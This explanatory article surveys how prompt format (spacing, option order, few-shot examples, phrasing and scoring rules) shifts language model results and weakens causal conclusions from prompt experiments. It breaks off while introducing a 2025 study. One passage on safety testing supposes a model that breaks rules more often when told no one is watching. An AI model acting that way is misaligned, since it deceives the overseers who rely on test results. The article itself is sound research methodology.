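# Prompt-format sensitivity and causal conclusions from language model experiments

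## What a prompt experiment is and where format enters

Prompt-format sensitivity is the tendency of a large language model to respond differently when the presentation of a task changes but the task itself does not. A large language model is a neural network that has learned from large amounts of text to assign a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Software builds the response by drawing one token after another from those probabilities. The *prompt* is the whole text that goes into the model in one trial. To find out why a model behaves as it does, researchers often change one thing in the prompt, compare the responses, and draw a causal conclusion, for example that a patient's sex alters the diagnosis or that a user's stated opinion makes the answer more likely to agree with it. Every such prompt also has a format, which may have affected the result.

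### Learning about a model from its responses

A prompt experiment does not require access to a model's internals. In *Machine Psychology*, Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) contrast this behavioral approach with mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network through its weights and activation patterns. They see practical advantages in studying behavior: outsiders can do it with commercial models whose makers keep the internals secret, it works with very large models, and it examines the interface through which people use the system. *MacBehaviour* (2024), which describes a software package for these experiments, also treats the model as a black box and takes its designs from psycholinguistics and cognitive psychology.

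The researcher begins with an *item*, which is a question, case or scenario considered apart from how it is written. She writes the item into a prompt, then makes a second prompt that differs in one feature, the *treatment*, which she changes on purpose to learn its effect. She sends both prompts to the model, usually many times. Each response is a *run*, and runs of the same prompt can differ by chance because the software samples tokens. She uses a *scoring rule* to turn each response into a number, then compares the average scores for the two prompts.

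The comparison supports a causal reading only if nothing else could have produced the difference. Suppose a user remarks "I think the answer is oxygen" and the model then answers oxygen more often. The user's opinion may have influenced the answer, or any mention of oxygen near the end of a prompt could make the word more probable in the response. A control sentence that mentions oxygen without endorsing it would help separate these explanations. Hagendorff and colleagues consider designing such controls a large part of what experimental psychology can offer here.

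### One item in two formats

Here is a complete prompt for the oxygen experiment, with the treatment in place:

```
Pick the correct option. Reply with A, B or C only.

Question: Which planet is closest to the Sun?
(A) Venus  (B) Mercury  (C) Mars
Answer: B

Question: Which gas makes up most of the air?
I think the answer is oxygen.
(A) Oxygen  (B) Nitrogen  (C) Argon
Answer:
```

The same prompt in an equivalent format looks like this:

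```
Pick the correct option. Reply with 1, 2 or 3 only.

QUESTION - Which planet is closest to the Sun?
1. Venus
2. Mercury
3. Mars
ANSWER - 2

QUESTION - Which gas makes up most of the air?
I think the answer is oxygen.
1. Oxygen
2. Nitrogen
3. Argon
ANSWER -
```

The item is the question about the air with its three candidate answers. The treatment is the sentence "I think the answer is oxygen." Deleting that sentence gives the untreated prompt, so two formats and two conditions make four prompts. The question about the planets, with its answer filled in, is a *few-shot example*, a solved example placed before the item to show what a response should look like. A prompt may contain several of these or none.

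*Format* is everything about an item's presentation that the researcher expects to leave the task unchanged. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) defines part of this idea exactly with a grammar. A basic field in the grammar consists of a descriptor ("Question"), a separator (a colon and a space) and a slot for text. Larger formats join several fields with a chosen spacing or number them as a list. Two formats are equivalent if the same rules build them from the same descriptors, so that they differ only in details such as capitals, separators, spacing and numbering style. The finished prompt joins the instruction, the formatted few-shot examples and the formatted item, whose answer slot is left empty for the model to fill. The instruction must match the labels. If the second prompt above had still asked for A,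 B or C, the task would have been garbled, and any drop in accuracy would have been due to the experimenter's mistake.

Sclar and colleagues kept the wording of the descriptors and the choice of few-shot examples fixed, which let them assume that equivalent formats share a meaning. A causal conclusion can depend on features that their grammar of formats doesn't vary. The format also includes option order, the choice and order of few-shot examples, and the phrasing of the instruction. A *paraphrase* rewords the instruction or the item and aims to keep its meaning ("Choose the right option" for "Pick the correct option"). Readers have more room to dispute that a paraphrase keeps the meaning than that replacing a colon with a dash does.

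The scoring rule also has to match the format, since nitrogen is "B" in one prompt and "2" in the other. Sclar and colleagues used two common rules for accuracy. Exact prefix matching checks whether the response begins with the expected answer, ignoring differences in capitals and spacing. Probability ranking counts an item as correct if the model assigns the expected answer a higher probability than any other valid option. A model that writes "It's nitrogen" fails the prefix match, though it might well have passed the ranking. For long free-form responses, researchers often have another language model judge the answer. The oxygen experiment measures agreement with the user, so a suitable rule gives 1 to a response that picks oxygen and 0 to any other.

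### The treatment effect and its missing index

Statisticians define a causal effect by comparing two outcomes, usually only one of which happens. *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986), which builds on Donald Rubin's work, defines two potential outcomes for every unit u (a patient, a pupil, a plot of land), which are its response if it receives the treatment and its response if it receives the control. The effect of the treatment on that unit is the difference between them. Holland insists that an effect is always relative to some alternative, so the effect of stating the user's opinion in a prompt compared with saying nothing is a different quantity from its effect compared with a neutral sentence about oxygen.

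For a language model the potential outcomes depend on the format as well. Let Y(treated, f) be the score for an item that appears with the treatment in format f, and Y(untreated, f) the score for the same item in the same format without it. The *treatment effect* in format f is then

τ(f) = Y(treated, f) − Y(untreated, f)

Because runs vary, each Y is the average score over all the runs the prompt could produce. An experiment with many items also averages the differences over the items.

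Asking a model the question about the air requires choosing a separator, labels and an order of options, so every measured effect is τ(f) for a particular format f. Papers seldom write the f, and Sclar and colleagues observed that they rarely report or discuss the choices behind a prompt template, on the assumption that those choices matter little. *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025), an experiment on politeness, uses typical notation. It defines Y(p) as the length of the response to a prompt p, where p includes the format but the format has no separate symbol. It measures the effect of politeness by sending a polite prompt and its non-polite counterpart to the same model.

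An explicit index is practical. In *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) use one for a related problem, the effect of changing how developers train a model. Their "recipe-specific treatment effect" has a symbol for the training recipe that the change modifies, which includes the architecture, data and random seeds. The effect can differ between recipes, and they call this difference a question of external validity. The difference between τ(f) and τ(g), where g is another format, is of the same kind.

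Writing the index also keeps apart two things that people tend to run together. A *format effect* is a change in measured behavior that format alone causes, such as a difference between Y(untreated, f) and Y(untreated, g). A *treatment-by-format interaction* is a variation in the treatment effect itself, so that τ(f) and τ(g) differ. Some invented figures for the oxygen experiment show how the two can come apart:

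| Format | Picks oxygen, no opinion stated | Picks oxygen, opinion stated | Treatment effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 10% | 30% | 20 points |
| Numbers | 25% | 45% | 20 points |
| Letters, options reversed | 10% | 12% | 2 points |

Replacing letters with numbers adds 15 points in both conditions, so the difference between them, the treatment effect, stays at 20. Reversing the options doesn't change the result for untreated prompts, but it nearly eliminates the treatment effect. A researcher who compared formats only on untreated prompts would have concluded that the order of the options didn't matter.

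The same caution applies to *spread*, Sclar and colleagues' measure of sensitivity, which is the best score minus the worst across a set of equivalent formats. The spread for the untreated prompts in the table is 15 points. Because it covers only one condition, we can't use it to tell whether format and treatment interact.

### Why a model allows a cleaner comparison than a person

Nobody can observe both potential outcomes of the same unit, which Holland called the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference." A pupil who has spent the year on a new arithmetic program, for example, cannot also have spent it on the old one. But someone who flicks a light switch on and off will feel sure of both outcomes. Holland spells out the assumptions behind this confidence, which are that the lamp responds the same way whenever one tries it (temporal stability) and that earlier flicks do not affect how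 it responds later (causal transience).

Testing a person under one condition can change how they respond under the next, because they may remember the question, get tired, or guess what the experimenter wants. *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs* (2025) identifies these carryover effects as the main source of error in studies that put each participant through both conditions. The usual remedy is to randomize the order of the conditions, but this can still leave a bias if one condition has a more lasting influence than the other.

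A language model is much more like the lamp. Answering a prompt does not change its weights, so a researcher can send the untreated and treated prompts in separate fresh sessions, and the model starts from the same state both times. *Recalibrating the Compass* (2025) presents this as an opportunity for communication research, where one simulated respondent can receive several versions of a message, a comparison researchers can seldom make with people.

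Researchers have to set up the experiment correctly to gain this advantage. *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) describes one setup that does this and one that does not. The experimenters gave Vicuna, a chat model they could access through a programming interface, a single trial per session. They used ChatGPT through its website and gave it a whole list of stimuli per session, so earlier items could influence later ones much as they would with a person. They ran each item 1,000 times on each model, enough to average out most of the randomness of sampling.

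Lin (2027) raises two further cautions in *From Prompts to Constructs*. A company may update a commercial model without announcing it, so the two conditions may have been run on different systems. Also, a thousand responses from fresh sessions are all draws from one model, so they are not independent in the way that a thousand participants are, and an analysis that treats them as people will overstate the certainty of its results.

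Careful work can deal with all of this without addressing format. Starting a fresh session equalizes the model's state before the prompt arrives, but format is part of the prompt. Even with identical starting states and unlimited runs, an experiment that used only format f would give the exact value of τ(f) but no information about τ(g) for another format g.

### From one format to a claim about the model

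When an experiment measures an effect in only one prompt format, its conclusion usually doesn't mention the format (for example, "the model defers to its users") and so covers formats that nobody tried. Such a conclusion may be wrong, because trivial format changes can shift scores substantially, and an interaction between format and the manipulated variable can hide an effect, inflate it or reverse its sign.

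Holland points out that an average effect over a population holds for each member only if the effect is constant. An investigator can partly check this assumption by splitting the population and estimating the effect in each part. Different estimates would show that the assumption is false, while similar estimates would make it more plausible. Likewise, a claim that drops the f assumes that τ(f) is roughly the same in every format the claim covers, and data from a single format cannot test this.

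The treatment raises a similar difficulty, because it too has to be put into words. "I think the answer is oxygen" and "My guess would be oxygen" both state the user's opinion. Epidemiologists call such variants versions of treatment. *Extending the sufficient component cause model* explains that if unrecognized versions act differently, a person no longer has one potential outcome under "treatment", and the effect has no single value. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) applies this point to prompts. An edit that changes the variable of interest also changes words, syntax and token statistics, so the paper calls every edit a compound treatment. "The effect of X" is therefore not a single quantity until researchers specify which wordings count.

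Yang and colleagues take three possible responses from the causal literature: specify the intervention tightly enough that its versions no longer matter, vary the wording and show that the effect is stable, or accept a meaningful average over wordings. A researcher has the same options with format, and her choice determines what she may claim.

If she fixes the format, her claim is about one prompt, and Lin recommends saying so with a qualifier such as "Under this exact wording". Hagendorff and colleagues similarly recommend treating personality questionnaire scores as describing a model under a specific system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), not as a general property of the model. If she wants to claim stability or an average, she has to name a *prompt population*, the range of prompts over which she means the conclusion to hold. She also needs to know the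 *variance components*, which are the amounts of variation in scores that come from items, formats, models and runs.

This matters when a model's behavior in tests is used as evidence about its safety in use. A developer might measure whether a model breaks a rule more often when the prompt says that no one is watching, and release the model partly because of the result. But the test prompts are in the developer's format, while users write in their own formats, with typing errors, pasted documents and text that other software adds around the request. Lin also notes that the sampling settings that give the most repeatable scores, such as always taking the most probable token, may be the ones that least resemble ordinary deployment.

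## How far spacing, order, examples and phrasing move the results

Format changes have shifted the accuracy of language models by a fraction of a percentage point to more than 70 points, depending on the kind of change and the model. The largest shifts occurred in models from 2020 to 2023. For two commercial models from 2025, even the most damaging kinds of change lower average accuracy by less than ten points, but that is still large compared with a treatment effect of three or four points.

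Nearly all of these measurements are of accuracy on questions with known answers, so they show how much format changes accuracy but not how much it changes the effect of a treatment.

### The choice and order of few-shot examples

Four solved examples in a prompt have 24 possible orders, and eight have 40,320. *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) showed that changing the order alone could move accuracy from nearly the best then known to random guessing. This happened at every model size tested, including the largest models of the time, and did not depend on a particular set of examples. An order that worked well for one model did not carry over to another, so researchers could not compile a list of good orders to use with any model.

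To choose an order for the examples, Lu and colleagues had the model write an artificial set of test questions and picked orders by the entropy of its predictions on that set (how evenly the predictions spread over the possible answers). They objected to testing orders on extra questions with known answers because the prompt would then depend on more labeled data than the examples it contains, and so would no longer be truly few-shot.

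Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, studied why GPT-3's few-shot accuracy varied by tens of percentage points with the order of the examples. They identified three biases, which Sadrieh (2026) lists in a master's thesis, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*. Majority-label bias favors the answer that occurs most often among the examples, recency bias favors the answers of the last examples, and common-token bias favors words that are frequent in the training text.

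The oxygen prompt shows how easily such a bias can enter an experiment. Its only solved example has the answer B, and nitrogen, the correct answer to the question about the air, is also option B. Majority-label bias and recency bias would both make the model pick nitrogen more often and so appear less inclined to agree with the user. An example with the answer A would push the model towards oxygen.

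Zhao and colleagues proposed a correction, contextual calibration, that also demonstrates the biases. The researcher replaces the item with text that has no content, such as "N/A", and records the probability the model gives each answer. Any preference among the answers must come from the rest of the prompt or from training. The researcher then fits an adjustment that makes these probabilities equal and applies it to the real items.

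Accounts differ on whether early or late examples influence the model more. *Order Matters* (2025) attributes the variation that Zhao and colleagues found to too much reliance on early examples, which is the opposite of a recency bias. Varying the order is therefore safer than correcting for an assumed bias toward early or late examples. The paper also separates the effects of choosing and ordering examples. It reports that strong examples often give weak results in a poor order, and that orders that work well everywhere are hard to find.

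### The order and labels of answer options

The order of the answer options in a multiple-choice question is also arbitrary. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023) studied its effect in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to the Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2026) cites their work as evidence that reordering the options significantly biases a model's choice.

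Reversing the options changes two things at once, because each answer that moves gets a new place in the list and a new letter. Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, distinguished a preference for a position from a preference for a letter. A third layout makes the difference visible:

```
Original        Reversed        Relabeled
(A) Oxygen      (A) Argon       (C) Oxygen
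(B) Nitrogen    (B) Nitrogen    (B) Nitrogen
(C) Argon       (C) Oxygen      (A) Argon
```

In the relabeled version, oxygen stays at the top but carries the letter C. Suppose the model picks oxygen less often in the reversed version than in the original. The letter is responsible if relabeling causes the same drop, and the position is responsible if relabeling causes no drop. As Sadrieh describes it, Zheng and colleagues' correction, PriDe, estimates the bias attached to each letter from a few items with permuted options, then removes that bias from the model's predictions.

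Such preferences can distort measures other than accuracy. If the user's favored answer is always option A, the measured rate of agreement with the user includes any preference the model has for A.

### Spacing, separators and capitals

Sclar and colleagues used their grammar to measure the effect of formatting details that readers hardly notice. They took 53 tasks (19 multiple-choice and 34 classification) from Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of language tasks with instructions written by people. For each task, they drew 10 equivalent formats at random and computed the spread on several LLaMA-2 and Falcon models, with one or five examples in the prompt.

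The median spread was 7.5 points. A fifth of the tasks had a spread of at least 15 points in every LLaMA-2 setting, and the largest spread was 76 points, for the LLaMA-2 model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The spread persisted with larger models, more few-shot examples and instruction tuning, which is further training on instructions paired with good responses.

Single changes could have drastic effects. These are some of the examples that Sclar and colleagues selected, each from a different task:

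| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" | 4.3% | 82.6% |
| Adding a space after a double colon | 7.6% | 63.8% |
| Labeling two sentences A and B instead of I and II | 36.0% | 61.4% |
| Writing the descriptors in lower case instead of capitals | 61.4% | 71.4% |

The task in the first row is to identify which of four kinds of stereotype a passage expresses. Random guessing would give about 25% accuracy, so 4.3% means the format systematically pushed the model towards wrong answers. These examples are extreme. When Sclar and colleagues ranked the options by probability, 11% of a random sample of single changes shifted accuracy by at least 5 points. With exact prefix matching, 24% did, which suggests that the scoring rule accounts for part of the sensitivity.

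Testing only 10 formats understates the full range, because the gap between the best and worst can only grow as more are tried. Going from 10 formats to 20 would raise the spread by at least 5 points in about 17% of tasks, so a spread means little unless one knows how many formats were tested. With an adaptive search over 320 formats, Sclar and colleagues found a median spread of 17.1 points and a maximum of 87.6 for LLaMA-2-70B, against 6.4 and 56.2 for GPT-3.5. The two models had different scoring rules, so their spreads are not cleanly comparable.

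Researchers cannot avoid format effects simply by ruling out certain bad formats. Sclar and colleagues tested 500 formats on each of 31 tasks with LLaMA-2-7B to see which features predict accuracy. The separator after a descriptor and the numbering style had the most influence on their own. In 43% of tasks, at least two separators gave accuracy distributions whose middle halves did not overlap. The same was true of numbering styles in 45% of tasks and of capitalization in 3%.

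The effect of a sequence of changes was unpredictable. Sclar and colleagues built chains of three formats, each differing from the last by one change. Accuracy rose or fell steadily in 32.4% of chains for multiple-choice tasks and 33.6% for other tasks, which is close to chance, since three numbers in random order rise or fall steadily a third of the time. A researcher who finds that one small change helps therefore can't infer from that whether another in the same direction will help further.

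Changing the prompt format can reverse a comparison between two models. Sclar and colleagues took cases in which one model beat another by at least 2 points in some format, and counted how often the loser won by at least 2 points in a different format. The probability of such a reversal was 14.1% for LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B, and 14.0% for LLaMA-2-7B and Falcon-7B. In 76% of the reversals for the first pair, and 47% for the second, both of the opposite results were statistically significant with 1,000 items. Two research groups that each used one format could therefore have published contradictory conclusions, both backed by statistically significant results. Testing more items would not have revealed the problem, because this kind of significance test accounts only for variation due to the sample of items.

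### The phrasing of the instruction

*State of What Art?* (Mizrahi et al., 2024), the largest early study of paraphrases, evaluated 20 models on 39 tasks with different wordings of the instructions, covering more than 6.5 million instances. According to Sadrieh, paraphrasing changed both the models' scores and their ranking.

Scores could vary very widely between prompts for models of that generation. Cao and colleagues (2024), whose figures Sadrieh also reports, found a gap of 45.48 points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, with the worst scoring only 9.38%. The 70B model did better on average than the 7B model, but its scores varied slightly more across prompts (a standard deviation of 0.156 against 0.133).

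These studies each vary mainly one aspect of the prompt. The DOVE dataset (2025), by Habba and colleagues, varies several together, including delimiters, option labels, instruction wording and few-shot examples. Varying them together can reveal effects that changing one at a time would miss, such as a separator that hurts performance only when combined with a certain phrasing.

Some sensitivity to phrasing may be a reasonable response to an unclear request. Xie and colleagues had Gemini-2.5-flash write ten variants of each of 12,000 instructions. Qwen-plus answered all 132,000 prompts, and Grok-4-fast scored the answers from 1 to 100. Instructions with higher average scores had less variation in score among their variants, and a linear fit accounted for 70% of the variance in the averages. The instructions that scored high and varied little typically used precise technical terms and gave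 explicit directions about how to answer. When Xie and colleagues rewrote prompts to include both, variation in scores on code-generation tasks fell by 40.7%.

The relation between averages and variation is weaker evidence than it looks. One bad answer among eleven both lowers the average and raises the standard deviation, and scores near the ceiling of 100 have little room to vary. Some variants also added irrelevant background or deliberate ambiguity, so they were not equivalent formats in the sense used here. The success of the rewriting is more informative, but the rewrites also changed more than format. In an example from Xie and colleagues, "Validate function parameters" is a narrower request than "Check the inputs". A model's answers may vary less after such a rewrite simply because there are fewer sensible ways to read the request.

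### Measurements on models from 2025

Most of the models discussed so far are obsolete. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested the commercial models Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 alongside six open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They used six multiple-choice benchmarks that cover general knowledge, science, mathematics and logic, and altered the prompts in four ways:

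- Word-level changes introduce typing errors, drop short function words, split or merge words, or insert extra spaces.
- Padding puts five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks before and after the text.
- Augmentation adds a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory restatement.
- Paraphrasing has GPT-4o reword the question.

To check that the task stayed the same, they had GPT-5 judge 2,400 questions with the four riskiest word-level changes. It found five that had lost information needed for the answer. Human experts labeled a smaller sample and agreed with the model's judgments 94% of the time.

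The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell, averaged over the benchmarks, with the most damaging change of each kind. The prompts contained no few-shot examples. The last column is the mean of the other four.

| Model | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrasing | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 | 2.58 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 | 5.13 |
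| Qwen3 32B | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 | 3.57 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.50 | 16.47 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 6.63 |
| Qwen3 4B | 9.27 | 7.17 | 0.79 | 1.18 | 4.60 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 | 4.23 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.08 | 10.51 | 5.31 | −0.01 | 5.72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 | 11.45 |

Word-level changes lowered every model's performance by a similar amount. The changes were also severe, as the default setting for typing errors gave each word a 50% chance of receiving one. This column therefore shows results for badly garbled text, and a user who mistypes a word or two should expect a smaller effect.

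Padding affected the models very differently. Five quotation marks at each end of the text lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by more than 21 points but hardly affected GPT-5. Five spaces at each end raised Claude's accuracy by about 1.5 points. A format that is harmless for one model can be a poor choice for another, as Sclar and colleagues had found with older models.

Paraphrasing lowered the scores of seven of the eight models by little more than a point at most. GPT-5 lost 5.66 points, but with only six benchmarks that estimate is imprecise (95% interval 0.69 to 12.35). Romanou and colleagues caution that rewording by a language model may standardize a question and make it easier. They cite Sun and colleagues (2024), who tested paraphrases written by people and found consistent losses. It would be premature to conclude from GPT-4o's paraphrases that rewording in general is safe.

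Multiple-choice questions also miss some ways that a format can lower accuracy. On HumanEval, where models write short programs, word-level changes lowered the accuracy of Qwen3 32B from 37.2% to 0.9%. The models copied split words from the prompt into their code, which then failed to run. But on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic problems, augmentation raised the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B from 53.8% to 65.6%.

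### Changes that cancel in the average

An average drop of a few points can coexist with large changes on individual items. Romanou and colleagues measured these with a formula that splits the variance of the scores. Let Y be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, D the item and P the format change. Then

Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)]

The first term is the variance, across items, of each item's average score over all the formats. It is large when some items are consistently easy and others consistently hard. The second term is the variance across formats within each item, averaged over the items. It is large when the model gets the same item right in one format and wrong in another. A model's *brittleness* is the second term's share of the total.

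Suppose a model answers only the first of two items correctly in format f and only the second in format g. Accuracy is 50% in both formats, so the spread is zero. Each item's average across the formats is also 50%, so the first term (variance between items) is zero. All the variance is in the second term (variance across formats within each item), which makes the model completely brittle by this measure despite the zero spread.

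The real models lay between the extremes. Brittleness was about half for most of the open-weight models and above a quarter for the commercial ones. An experiment with only a handful of scenarios is therefore much more sensitive to format than an average over thousands of benchmark questions would suggest, because the changes have fewer items over which to cancel out.

Romanou and colleagues generated only one response per prompt, so the second term also includes any random variation between runs. They therefore call it an upper bound. The share also depends on which prompt changes are tested, and a harsher set would raise it. Researchers can use it to compare models under the same changes, but it isn't a fixed property of a model.

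### Rankings, reasoning and newer models

A single format change altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. This counts any change in order, even between two models with almost equal scores, so it is a much looser criterion than the significant reversals that Sclar and colleagues counted. Rank correlations better show how much the rankings changed. Without few-shot examples, the correlation between the original and new rankings was about 0.63 for line breaks and 0.67 for quotation marks, but 0.91 for extra spaces around punctuation (1 means an identical order). Few-shot examples made rankings more stable.

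Two prompt changes together usually hurt performance more than one. For Qwen3 8B on the knowledge benchmark MMLU, some pairs lowered accuracy by up to about 45%, and the result depended on the order in which Romanou and colleagues applied the two changes.

Romanou and colleagues found that writing out its reasoning before answering made Claude Opus 4.5 only slightly less sensitive to three of the most harmful word-level changes. The changes lowered its score by 2.79 points when it answered directly and by 2.38 points when it reasoned first, a statistically significant difference. A model judge also rated the reasoning itself as slightly worse when the prompt contained errors, which may explain why it did not help more.

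Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning to save computation, so they did not test it with full reasoning, and they treat its accuracy as a lower bound. They also did not test the models that followed Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, and it would be a mistake to apply the table's figures to them. The table also gives no firm basis for assuming steady progress, since GPT-5 lost more on average than the much smaller Qwen3 4B.

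### Why equivalent prompts give different answers

The three biases that Zhao and colleagues found partly explain these effects. Training text leads a model to favor common words and answers that have just occurred several times. These tendencies are useful for predicting ordinary text, but in a test question they can pull the model's answer away from the one the content supports.

That does not explain why a colon or a line break should matter. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, propose a more general account based on the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that represent the prompt at each layer of the network. Let h₀ and h₁ be the hidden states for two prompts with the same meaning, and π(y | h) the probability of the correct answer y. A first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a curved function by a straight line near a point, gives

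log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀) ≈ ∇ log π(y | h₀) · (h₁ − h₀)

The gradient ∇ log π shows how strongly the log probability responds to a small change in each number of the hidden state. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of two vectors cannot exceed the product of their lengths, so

|log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀)| ≤ ‖∇ log π(y | h₀)‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

where the left side is the difference as the linear approximation gives it. If the network brought equivalent prompts close together, the right side would be small and the two answers would have nearly the same probability. Liu and Chu found that this does not happen. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between equivalent prompts rose from near zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient became smaller along the way, but not by enough to stop the bound from rising. An image classifier that they examined for comparison largely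 did the reverse, grouping pictures of the same class more tightly over most of its depth.

Of the kinds of change they compared, typing errors moved the hidden state furthest, followed by irregular spacing, capitals and punctuation, and then by paraphrases that replaced one to three words. They attribute this ranking to models reading tokens rather than letters, since a misspelled word breaks into different tokens while a paraphrase leaves most of the prompt's tokens unchanged. The ranking fits Romanou and colleagues' results for most models.

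Earlier findings are consistent with this. Sclar and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify which of ten formats a prompt used from LLaMA-2-7B's last hidden state, as the model begins its answer. The classifier was at least 98% accurate on all 31 tasks they analyzed. Sadrieh reports that Aissi and colleagues (2025) found that models group prompts by shared words more than by shared meaning.

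The Taylor account has gaps. A large difference in the answers is possible under a high upper bound but not guaranteed, and a linear approximation is reliable only for small distances. The comparison with the image classifier is also uneven. Liu and Chu scaled the classifier's vectors to length one, which limits any distance between them to 2, so the distance of 70 they report for the language model must come from unscaled vectors. Some of the rise may reflect longer vectors in later layers.

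Liu and Chu ran a causal test in which they forced two prompts' hidden states to be equal at a chosen layer, and sensitivity fell. This confirms that the format acts through the hidden states, although some drop was expected, because prompts that share a state partway through the network have fewer ways left to differ. All of their models had at most 4 billion parameters, so the account still needs testing on larger ones.

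They also found that, in all but two of the models, the template around a question explained more of the variation in the raw output scores (logits) than the question did. This could happen without the template changing many answers, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

### Whether training removes the sensitivity

Sadrieh reviews several studies in which larger model size and ordinary instruction tuning raised average performance but left most of the sensitivity to prompt format in place. Corrections that users apply afterwards, such as contextual calibration or averaging over several phrasings, do not change the model, so the sensitivity returns when users stop applying them.

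Researchers have therefore tried to reduce this sensitivity through training. The simplest method is to train the model on several phrasings of each example. Others add a penalty when two phrasings lead to different answers or to hidden states that lie far apart. Sadrieh compared these approaches on four models from two families and found that they share a difficulty, which is that different phrasings produce conflicting gradients. A gradient gives the direction in which training should adjust each parameter. For 57% of the parameters, at least two phrasings produced adjustments in opposite directions, and averaging them canceled about a fifth of the total adjustment.

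One version of his remedy, Prompt-TIES, uses a procedure developed for merging separately trained models. It discards the smallest adjustments, determines whether most phrasings would increase or decrease each parameter, and averages only the adjustments in that direction. A second version, Prompt-DARE, discards adjustments at random and scales up the rest.

When all of a model's parameters were trained, methods that penalize differences across phrasings nearly halved the variation across phrasings on individual examples, with little loss of accuracy. Ordinary training on several phrasings improved accuracy the most but did not reliably reduce that variation. The gains from penalizing differences held on data similar to the training data but did not transfer to other data.

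Sadrieh also found that, on average, 54% of the variation on individual examples came from the interaction between the phrasing and the example, and on some tasks more than 70% did. A phrasing that helps with one question hurts with another, and one phrasing was rarely the best or the worst for every example, so no single well-chosen phrasing can solve the problem.

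## Telling format effects from scoring errors and chance

When a model's accuracy differs between two formats, the model may have chosen different answers, it may have worded the same answers in a way that the scoring rule missed, or the difference may be due to chance and no larger than the gap between two runs of a single prompt. Accuracy figures alone cannot separate these cases. Sclar and colleagues scored answers by exact prefix matching and probability ranking, which can both miss a correct answer. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so their measure of brittleness is an upper bound. Some of the sensitivity these two studies report may therefore come from scoring or chance.

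### How a scoring rule misses a correct answer

Suppose one format of the question about the air ends with "Reply with A, B or C only" and another ends with "Choose the right option". The model picks nitrogen (option B) both times. It writes "B" after the strict instruction, but after the looser one it might write any of the responses below. The middle columns show which option each of two simple scoring rules would record.

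| Response | First character | Last capital letter standing alone | Human reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| `B` | B | B | B |
| `The answer is B.` | None | B | B |
| `B. Argon (C) makes up under 1%.` | B | C | B |
| `Argon is rare, so nitrogen.` | A | None | B |

Each rule misreads half of these responses, so measured accuracy could fall to 50% in the looser format even though the model's choices are the same. The last response begins with an A, so an experiment on deference that used the first rule would count it as agreement with the user.

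*BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) distinguishes parsing failures, in which the rule extracts no answer, from matching failures, in which it extracts the answer but does not mark it correct. Pattern matching substantially underestimated the accuracy of many of the 36 models tested. Even a small formatting difference can cause an error. In an example from *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025), a model states its final answer plainly, but a string comparison fails because the answer is wrapped in a typesetting command.

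*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) scored one set of Qwen3-8B responses to 1,319 arithmetic problems in three ways. Accuracy was 90.37% when the scorer took the last number in the response, 87.87% when it took the number after a marker, and 54.59% when it searched for certain phrases and equals signs. Because the responses were identical, the gap of almost 36 points came from scoring alone, and it is larger than most of the format effects reported for recent models. Scoring can also reverse a comparison between models. In *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), Gemma-3-27B beat Qwen-3-32B on MMLU when answers were scored by pattern matching, but lost when they were scored by human readers or by a model judge.

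Probability ranking avoids parsing but has a different weakness. In its simplest form, the software compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token and records the most probable letter as the model's answer. *Look at the Text* (2024) explains that researchers adopted this method partly because early models such as GPT-3 followed instructions too poorly for anyone to interpret their free text.

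Two templates from *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) show how format can interfere with ranking options by first-token probability. One ends with "I select:", so the next token is naturally the number of an option. Another asks for the form "I have chosen option [choice]", so a model that follows the instruction gives nearly all the probability to the word "I". The option letters share what is left. If A gets perhaps 0.02% and B 0.01%, the ranking would record A even if the full response was "I have chosen option B". *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token ranking badly misrepresented the written answers of instruction-tuned models and was more sensitive to format than those answers were.

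### Hua and colleagues' case that sensitivity is an artifact

Hua and colleagues asked how much of the reported sensitivity comes from such scoring rules. They tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (LLaMA-3.1, Qwen2, Gemma-2 and Ministral) and three commercial ones (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash) on six benchmarks. Three are multiple-choice tests (ARC-Challenge, OpenbookQA and GPQA Diamond), and three ask for free-form answers about stories (NarrativeQA), mathematics (MATH) and facts (SimpleQA).

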